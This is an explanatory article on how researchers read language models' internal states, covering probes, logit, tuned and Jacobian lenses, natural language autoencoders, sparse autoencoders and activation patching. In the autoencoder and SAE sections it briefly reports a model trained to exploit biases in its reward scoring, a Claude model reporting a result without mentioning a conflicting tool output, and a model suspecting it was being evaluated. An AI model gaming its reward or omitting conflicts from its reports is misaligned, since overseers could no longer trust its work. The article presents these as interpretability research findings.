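# What large language models represent internally between input and output

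## What happens between the prompt and the next word

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A user supplies opening text, called the prompt, and the model extends it piece by piece until the answer is complete. Most LLMs are transformers, which run text through a stack of similar stages called layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

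Training determined what those layers compute by adjusting billions of numbers until the network's predictions were good. No programmer chose the computations, so researchers have had to work out afterwards what the network does. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, has found a good deal in the middle layers that never appears in the text. These findings bear on the common claim that LLMs only pick the next word.

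### From text to vectors

The prompt "So long and thanks for" is an example from Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). Before the network runs, a separate program splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token is a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with a space attached. The program splits other languages more finely, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words. For simplicity, this section treats each of the five words in the prompt as one token.

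The model then looks up each token in a learned table and retrieves its embedding, a fixed list of numbers. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an LLM that has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. The largest models use tens of thousands. At this stage, each of the five vectors depends only on its own token, so the vector for "for" is the same one the model would look up in "waiting for the bus".

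### What the layers add

Each of the five vectors now becomes the start of a residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of it that most later work adopts. Every layer reads from the stream, meaning that it multiplies the vector by learned matrices, and writes to it, meaning that it adds its result back in. For one position and one layer $\ell$:

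$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is what the attention heads add, and $m$ is what the feed-forward part adds. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to a later one. At "for", a head multiplies the vector there by a matrix to get a query, and it multiplies the vector at every position so far by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. If the weights are 0.7 for "thanks", 0.2 for "long" and 0.1 for "for" itself, the head mixes the three values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another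 matrix and adds the result to the stream at "for". The values therefore supply the information that the head copies, and the match between query and keys determines how much comes from each position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its own result to the stream.

Attention in these models carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. The stream at "long" can take in information from "So" but not from "thanks", and only the last position has access to the whole prompt. Elhage and colleagues show how much depends on this movement of information by considering a transformer with no layers. It can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Given "So long and thanks for", it could use only "for" to predict the next word.

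The feed-forward part of a layer processes each position separately. It maps the vector onto a larger set of artificial neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a function that reduces or zeroes some of their values, and projects the result back to the original size. The stream at "for" now also holds information from the earlier words, so this step can respond to the phrase. For example, it could make words that fit the title of a Douglas Adams novel more likely.

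According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, the vector at each position in the stream starts out holding little more than the identity of the token there, and by the end of the stack a single matrix multiplication can turn it into a prediction. Researchers are most interested in the layers in between.

### From the last vector to a word

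To get a prediction, the network multiplies the final residual stream at "for" by the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one number, the token's logit. A function named softmax converts logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a logit gap of 0.29 produces the difference between "all" and "the".

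A forward pass is one run of the network from input tokens to these scores. A simple routine outside the network then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If it picks "all", the software appends "all" to the text and runs the network again, and this time "the" gets a probability of 0.77 and "your" gets 0.17. The loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end.

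### What a new pass starts with

The model reuses earlier computation as it repeats this loop. When the sixth token arrives, the model has already computed keys and values for the first five at every layer. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the standard practice of storing and reusing them, called KV caching. The model processes the whole prompt in parallel once. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that each later pass computes only the newest position, whose heads use all the stored keys and values.

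Reuse is safe because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Adding "all" to the text cannot change any activation (the value of an internal state on a given input) at the five positions before it, so recomputing them would give the same numbers. The stored keys and values are computed from the residual stream, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues that they carry no information beyond it. The text determines the residual stream, and therefore everything in the cache. The cache saves the model from repeating computation. If the layers at "thanks" have identified the sentence as a farewell, heads at later positions can use that result without deriving it again.

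An attention head in layer 20 can read earlier positions only through keys and values computed from layer 20's input at those positions. A result that first appears in the last few layers at "thanks" is therefore available only to the last few layers at "for", and the final layer's output feeds only the unembedding. When a pass ends, the next pass can use the chosen token, which enters the first layer as a new embedding, and the intermediate states at all earlier positions, each available only at its own depth and above.

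### Concepts as directions

The 4,096 numbers at a position have no labels. Saying that this vector represents a property, such as the text being in French, means at least that its values differ systematically between inputs with that property and inputs without it. This is a claim about correlation and implies nothing about awareness or understanding.

Most of the research assumes that the regularity is simple, with each concept corresponding to a direction in the space of activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace this idea to a finding from older work on word embeddings, that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". If that holds across such pairs, adding the same vector to any male word's vector gives roughly the vector for its female counterpart. *A Unifying Perspective on Language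 Model Representations* (2026) states the general hypothesis that an internal state is the sum of one vector for each concept present.

A toy model with three dimensions makes this concrete. Let the direction for "plural" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction for "French" be (0, 0, 1), both of length one. A state that contains plural at strength 2 and French at strength 3 is

$$2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 3 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 3)$$

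The concept "plural" is spread across the first two entries of this vector. Its strength is the dot product of the vector and the "plural" direction, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 + 0 × 3 = 2. Adding or subtracting a multiple of one concept's direction changes the strength of that concept and leaves the other unchanged.

This works cleanly because the two directions are perpendicular. If "past tense" instead had the direction (1, 0, 0), the same state would show past tense at strength 1.2, even though none was added, because of spillover from "plural". A three-dimensional space has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions, and an LLM has to keep track of far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, even random directions are close to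 perpendicular, which keeps the spillover small.

Researchers don't yet know how well real models fit this picture. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version looks false. For example, researchers have found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many findings support the weak version, but each concerns a particular concept, model and layer, and may not hold for others. For example, GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. The mathematical arguments for expecting straight directions apply only to the last layer, just before the unembedding, so the case for them in the middle layers rests on experiments.

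### Decodable and causally used

Suppose the toy state (1.2, 1.6, 3) is the final residual stream of a model with two possible next words, "bonjour" and "hello", whose unembedding rows are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The logits are then 3 and −3, which gives "bonjour" a probability of 99.8%. Subtracting the plural component changes the state to (0, 0, 3) but leaves both logits unchanged. Reversing the French component instead swaps the logits, so "hello" gets the 99.8% probability.

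Both pieces of information are decodable, meaning that someone with the right tool could read them from the activation. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. But only the French component is causally used, meaning that altering it changes the output in the way one would expect from its content. A successful probe shows that information is present, but an intervention is needed to determine whether the model relies on it.

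The gap also appears in networks that learned from data. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the latest one still open. A probe could estimate the depth of nesting, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on those versions. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. However, further interventions on queries and keys suggested that the depth and distance signals help to direct this attention. A removal that has no effect therefore shows that the model can do without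 the information in that place, but not that no part of the model uses it.

In larger models, too, how well a probe can decode information is only loosely related to how much that information affects the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four LLMs on relations between a concept and the broader one it falls under. Accuracy at decoding the relation ran from about 0.5 to 0.9, while the score for causal influence on the model's word predictions mostly lay between 0.35 and 0.7. In Qwen3 14B, the relation could often be decoded reasonably well but had little influence. A probe's weights also don't show which parts of an activation affect the model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by removing features from a model, using a probe for truthfulness to select them. Removing features chosen for both their closeness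 to the probe's direction and how active they were changed the model's behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those chosen for closeness alone.

Whether a model uses a representation also depends on which output it is producing. In the toy model, the plural component would matter a great deal if the candidates were "chat" and "chats". *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from Anthropic's experiments. Researchers replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while a Claude model processed a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue it.

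### Three meanings of "it only predicts the next token"

The familiar description of LLMs can express three different claims, and people often move between them without notice.

In ordinary language models, each forward pass produces a single token. Some developers train models to produce several tokens per pass, and *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents one way to do this.

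In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model processes existing text and is scored on the probability it gave to each actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.693 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.605 for a probability of 0.01, according to *next token prediction*, a short online explainer. If the text after "So long and thanks for" continued with "all", a model that gave "all" a probability of 0.44 would receive a penalty of 0.82. Training scores all positions in a text together. Because later positions draw on earlier ones, a poor prediction late in a text also leads to adjustments in how the model processes much earlier tokens, as *next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out.

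The claim correctly describes pretraining, but models now go through further training. Developers tune them on instructions with sample answers, which still scores tokens one at a time, and then apply reinforcement learning, which can reward an answer as a whole. The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) emphasize this later training in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. They compare LLMs to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as one. Their point concerns what a model is for, and accepting it doesn't require any view on what happens between the layers.

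The remaining claim, which can be called the one-step account, is that the computation inside a forward pass concerns only the next token. Neither of the other claims implies it. Kelly observes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that naming the training pressure that produced a system does not describe the system, and the essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise distinguishes the process that shaped a model from what the model computes. A network that emits one token per pass and was trained by scoring one token at a time might prepare only that token, or it might also carry information for a word ten tokens away if doing so lowered the penalty later on. The one-step account could also hold for some tasks and fail for others. The answer depends on what the activations contain and what the model does with them.

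## Reading internal states with probes and lenses

An activation in a middle layer is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers. Researchers have built tools that turn these numbers into something a person can read: an answer to a predetermined question, a ranked list of words, a paragraph of English or a handful of active features. These tools can mislead, often because they add information that the activation lacks.

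### Linear probes

A probe answers a question that the researcher fixes in advance, for instance which part of speech a word has. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text, saves the activation $h$ at each word from one chosen layer, and pairs it with the correct answer. The probe then computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ has one row for each possible answer. The dot product of a row with $h$ gives that answer a score, $b$ adds a constant to each score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with logits. For example, a probe could have the row (0, 0, 1) and the constant −1 for "French", and all zeros for "not French". In the earlier toy state (1.2, 1.6, 3), the third number gave the strength of "French", so the scores are 3 − 1 = 2 for "French" and 0 for "not French", and the probability of French is 88%.

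Training adjusts only the probe's $W$ and $b$, not the language model. A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit its training examples by chance, so researchers measure its accuracy on activations held out from training. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where the property becomes easy to read.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. If 90% of the words in a text are not names, a probe that always predicts "not a name" is right 90% of the time without using any information from the model's internal states. Researchers therefore compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. They can also use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each label. A probe that always predicts "not a name" gets 100% on one label and 0% on the other, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

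### How a probe can score well for the wrong reason

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on wav2vec2, a transformer that processes recorded speech. At the best layer for each, one probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy, and the other identified the individual speech sound, or phone, with 70.3%. The two tasks have different labels and different levels of difficulty, so comparing these accuracies doesn't show whether speakers or phones take up more of the model's activations.

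A probe can also succeed by reading a different property from the one in its labels. Many words, such as "happiness", almost always belong to one grammatical category. If an activation encodes which word is at its position, a probe can learn the usual category of thousands of words. It could then predict grammatical categories well even if the model didn't represent them.

A probe can learn a task from its training labels instead of reading the answer from the model's internal states. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that each "happiness" might be a 7 and each "run" a 3, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The language model can't have represented labels that someone made up afterwards, so the probe can do well only by memorizing which word has which label. If a probe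 scores 97% on real categories and 92% on random ones, memorization could explain most of its success. A probe that scores 95% and 70% gives better evidence that the model represents the real categories, even though it scores lower on them. More flexible probes are better at memorizing, which is one reason researchers prefer linear ones.

Control tasks don't rule out every correlated property. In 2021, Hewitt and others introduced conditional probing, which gives the probe a control variable, such as the word's identity, and measures what the activation adds to it. A 2022 survey by Yonatan Belinkov, which Shen and colleagues summarize, adds that results can reflect quirks of the dataset or the probe's design, and that researchers find only the properties they thought to look for.

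### Predicting the activation from its features

Shen and colleagues deal with both the comparison problem and the correlation problem by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe takes human-readable features, such as a word's identity and its grammatical role, and uses a form of linear regression to predict the activation. The score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the prediction misses:

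$$UV = \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the predicted activation and $\bar h$ is the average one. The researcher fits the probe with all the features, removes one set, fits it again and measures how much the unexplained variance rises. Suppose the unexplained variance is 40% with all the features, 60% without word identity and 43% without grammar. Grammar then explains three percentage points of the variance that word identity can't, which can be compared directly with the 20 points lost by removing word identity.

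The researchers applied this to three versions of wav2vec2 and to BERT, an older text transformer, using audiobook recordings and their transcripts. In the basic version of wav2vec2, speech sounds (phones) contributed more to the activations than speaker identity did, although speakers were easier to decode. In a version tuned to recognize speakers, the top layers consisted almost entirely of speaker information. Phones explained hardly any of the variance in those layers, but an ordinary probe could still identify them at well above the baseline rate. The experiment also tested whether probes can decode grammar only because they can identify words. In BERT and in the speech models, removing grammatical features raised the error even when the probe had the words, so word identity does not fully explain why probes can decode grammar, although words contributed more than grammatical features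 did.

These contributions depend on which features the researcher includes and how fully each set of features describes its subject. The method is also observational, and a small share of the variance may still matter a great deal to the output.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe needs labeled examples for every new question. A lens needs none, because it uses the model's own vocabulary as its set of labels. The simplest is the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the unembedding early, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

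$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies just before it. The result is a ranked list of every token in the vocabulary. This can work because all layers add to the same residual stream, so information that a middle layer writes in the output format can stay there until the end. But middle layers don't have to use that format.

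*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the logit lens to a prompt that requires Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars on the way to the answer "red". In the model's upper layers, the lens ranked "Mars" first, then "red" in later layers. Below about 58% of the model's depth, it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

The tuned lens is meant to fix this by learning a translation for each layer. Before applying the unembedding, it multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, both trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It predicts the output better than the other lenses at every depth. But on the Mars prompt, its top word was already "red" 38% of the way through the layers, and "Mars" never came first.

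This follows from training the lens to predict the model's output. If activations that carry "Mars" tend to come before the word "red", the lens learns to output "red". The tuned lens can also infer what kind of token comes next and output the most likely one. The Anthropic researchers found that in the first third of the layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant vector. That vector is the same for every input, so almost none of the advantage came from reading the activation.

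### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how changing the residual stream at a middle layer affects the final residual stream, whereas the tuned lens fits a correlation between them. A small change at layer $\ell$ and position $s$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones, whose attention heads read from position $s$. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size. Each entry of the Jacobian matrix gives the change in one number of the final stream per unit change in one number of the stream at layer $\ell$.

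The effect differs from one text to another, so the lens uses an average:

$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\ s,\ u \ge s}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{u}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{s}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The average runs over a set of prompts $p$, over starting positions $s$, and over the same and all later positions $u$. The Anthropic researchers used a thousand sequences of 128 tokens. For Sonnet 4.5 they measured the effect on the stream just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. The lens then applies the averaged matrix in place of all the layers above:

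$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

A toy model with three tokens, leaving out the rescaling, shows how the logit lens can fail. The logits for "Mars", "red" and "salt" are the first, second and third numbers of the final stream. In a middle layer, the model happens to store the concept of Mars along the third axis, so the activation is (0, 0, 2). The logit lens ranks "salt" first, which is meaningless because the third axis represents Mars in that layer.

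Now increase the third number by one unit in four different contexts. In all four, this raises the logit for "Mars" by 1, at the same position or a later one. In one context the text asks for the planet's color, and there it also raises the logit for "red" by 2. The average effects are 1 for "Mars", 0.5 for "red" and 0 for "salt". These form the third column of $J$, the only one that matters for this activation:

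$$J h = 2 \times (1,\ 0.5,\ 0) = (2,\ 1,\ 0)$$

Softmax turns these logits into 67% for "Mars", 24% for "red" and 9% for "salt". A Jacobian from the color question alone would have given logits of (2, 4, 0) and put "red" first. Averaging Jacobians across prompts emphasizes what the activation tends to make the model say and downplays how the model uses it in any one prompt.

The J-lens assigns every token a direction at each layer, given by that token's row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. Taking the dot product of an activation with one of these J-lens vectors gives a probe for that word without any labeled examples. The same vectors define the J-space. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a mixture of all the vectors could reproduce any activation, and the definition allows only a few at a time. A point belongs to the J-space if it has the form

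$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where the $v_i$ are J-lens vectors, $S$ is a small selection of them, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The choice of $k$ is somewhat arbitrary. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and everything else in the activation lies outside the J-space. The component never explained more than a tenth of the variance in the models studied.

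The researchers compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets included arithmetic, multilingual questions, misspelled words and poetry. A lens succeeded on a prompt if it ranked the concept among its top tokens at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its margin over the logit lens was small on multi-step facts and larger on four of the other sets. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in two sets where the next token was a period or a line break.

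Deleting a concept's J-lens direction on the multi-step questions also changed the output about twice as much as deleting the direction that either of the other two lenses gave for it. However, the researchers chose concepts with single-token names, which suit any lens that reads out tokens, so the test doesn't measure how many concepts such a lens would miss in ordinary use.

### Why the J-lens works, and where it fails

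In a commentary published alongside one by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests why a tool defined by its effects on output words might also reveal intermediate results. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 in a single forward pass, a model will naturally compute 7 at some point. Layers communicate only through the residual stream, so the 7 has to be there, presumably as a direction. Nanda therefore expects the stream to contain a kind of working memory.

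Nanda illustrates the link to words with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the feed-forward layers retrieve facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before either is needed to continue the text. Many other names also lead to "basketball", and many later computations might use it, so it is efficient for them all to share one direction, much as different parts of a program share a common interface. One of the things a model can do with the concept is output the word, so strengthening the shared direction makes "basketball" more likely to appear later, on average across many texts.

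The word is unlikely to come directly after "Jordan", so the effects on later positions matter. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Nanda also suggests why the shared direction might end up near the one for the output word. Many circuits have to use the same direction, but which direction hardly matters, so even a slight bias toward the output direction in training updates could accumulate while other influences cancel out.

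The same account explains why the J-lens differs from the tuned lens. A fitted map such as the tuned lens predicts what usually appears at the final layer when "basketball" is present at the current one, so its output includes whatever later layers typically work out from "basketball". The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains. Nanda presents these arguments as a best guess. On this account, the J-lens also only approximates the working memory, because concepts need not correspond to tokens. For example, many models split numbers into single digits but may well have a direction for twenty-two.

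The Anthropic researchers report the same weakness. "Prompt injection", the name for an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how these concepts relate. The concepts that can appear depend on the model's vocabulary too. Qwen, a family of Chinese models, has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. When Nanda's team applied the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, a token meaning "what does it mean" often appeared on ambiguous sentences such as crossword clues, puns and isolated lines of verse. English-language models may have a similar representation that the lens can't show because they have no single token for it.

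In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. This may be because these layers contain little the model could put into words, or because the averaged Jacobian is a poor approximation so far from the output. Some readouts in the middle layers make no sense either, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. Nanda's team built its lens from only 25 prompts and reproduced the results on multilingual questions and misspellings, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. The team couldn't tell whether these failures were due to the weaker model or a mistake in its own tests.

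### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in ordinary prose, so they are not limited to single tokens. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the method as a round trip from activation to text and back, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain it in detail in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the original activation from the description alone.

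Training rewards a small reconstruction error. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is exact. Their finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so converting activations to words and back lost between 20% and 40% of the variance.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person. A verbalizer that starts as an unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense, because it hasn't been trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained it on text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus read a passage and listed what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of it. This made the descriptions readable, but it also means that the verbalizer first learned to imitate one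 model's guesses about another's internal states. That stage alone brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it further.

The researchers tested NLAs on three Claude models, using five tasks in which they knew what information to expect, such as a user's occupation. Descriptions became more useful on these tasks as reconstruction improved, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the results can't show that NLAs are better than other methods. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so it depended mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

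A description can still contain things that aren't in the activation. Given a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a chronicle the passage did not mention. Such false claims were common, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighboring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but a false claim on the right subject also improved reconstruction. The wrong Korean chronicle still indicates to the reconstructor that the subject is Korean history, which may be why training doesn't remove such errors.

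Those checks work only for claims about the text, which a person can read. There is nothing to check a claim about the model's computation against. For this reason, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study, uses the word "implausible" rather than false when an NLA describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs, since the model's computation could conceivably involve dogs. The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it can infer things from an activation that the original model never inferred. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

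The best support for NLAs comes from cases where other evidence confirmed a description. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this.

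NLAs require a lot of computation because they generate about 500 tokens of text for each activation, so researchers usually read only selected positions and can miss things. In a test where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote openly that it suspected an evaluation, reading descriptions from 50 randomly chosen tokens revealed the suspicion less often than reading the model's answer did.

### Learned features or the model's own neurons

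Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also reconstruct activations, but from a learned list of features instead of a description. An SAE approximates an activation as

$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the fixed direction for one feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training favors accurate reconstruction with few active features, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one input. To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher or another model looks at the texts on which it is most active. If these are all about the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature gets that name.

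The case for SAEs began with neurons, the units inside each layer's feed-forward part. Many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" and presented learned features as a way past it.

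One limitation of SAEs is that the features they find depend on their training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated investigator examine a model trained to exploit known biases in the scoring system that had rewarded it. An SAE trained on general text had features for particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The SAE did not reliably help the investigator find the cause of the model's behavior, but an NLA did.

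In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong about neurons. Cammarata returned to an image-recognition network that had supplied the classic examples of polysemantic neurons, including one that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Changing the network's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, whereas earlier work had found almost none that were.

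Cammarata reports similar results for language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining untidiness to neurons that start responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where "iy" doesn't appear, so the combination would look arbitrary without this history. But Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

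Two technical papers support parts of this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, which removes one argument for training a separate network. They also used these neurons to trace causes through a model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse, behave predictably and can be captured by short descriptions.

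Among the critics quoted in the news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Hilton's figure concerns a different question from Cammarata's, since most neurons could have a recognizable job even if the way they work together remained almost entirely unexplained.

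inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the sparsity numbers of Tigges and colleagues come from one model, which runs only a few of its feed-forward blocks, called experts, on each token. In that model, keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, about 7.8%, raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep for the same increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold, which makes the larger models harder to follow neuron by neuron.

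The best-supported claim in the dispute is that neurons are more usable than researchers believed in 2023. It is less clear whether they are the right unit for reading a model's internal states. Probes and lenses read the residual stream, which sums the contributions of all the neurons and attention heads in earlier layers. Even if every neuron had one clear function, a researcher would still have to work out which combination of contributions represented "Mars".

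## Testing what internal states do by changing them

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe or lens reads from an activation, researchers change the activation and measure the effect on the output. The most common method is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Activation patching, step by step

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris".

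*PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, describes the experiment's three forward passes. First, the model processes the clean prompt while the researcher saves its activations. It then processes the corrupted prompt, which provides a baseline. In the last pass, it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the one from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream from the altered state.

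The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, normalizes the result like this:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

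The patch restored 75% of the effect. Before the patch, the model rated "Paris" about 7 times as likely as "Rome". With the patch, it rated "Rome" about 12 times as likely as "Paris", even though the prompt still named the Louvre.

Researchers learn little from a single patch, so they repeat the third pass for every layer and position. Some results are guaranteed. If the landmark is a single token, patching the residual stream there before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one and scores 1. Patching the last position after the final layer also scores 1, because that vector alone determines the prediction. The results in between are informative because they show the depth at which the decisive information moves from the landmark to the end of the prompt.

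### Choices that change the result

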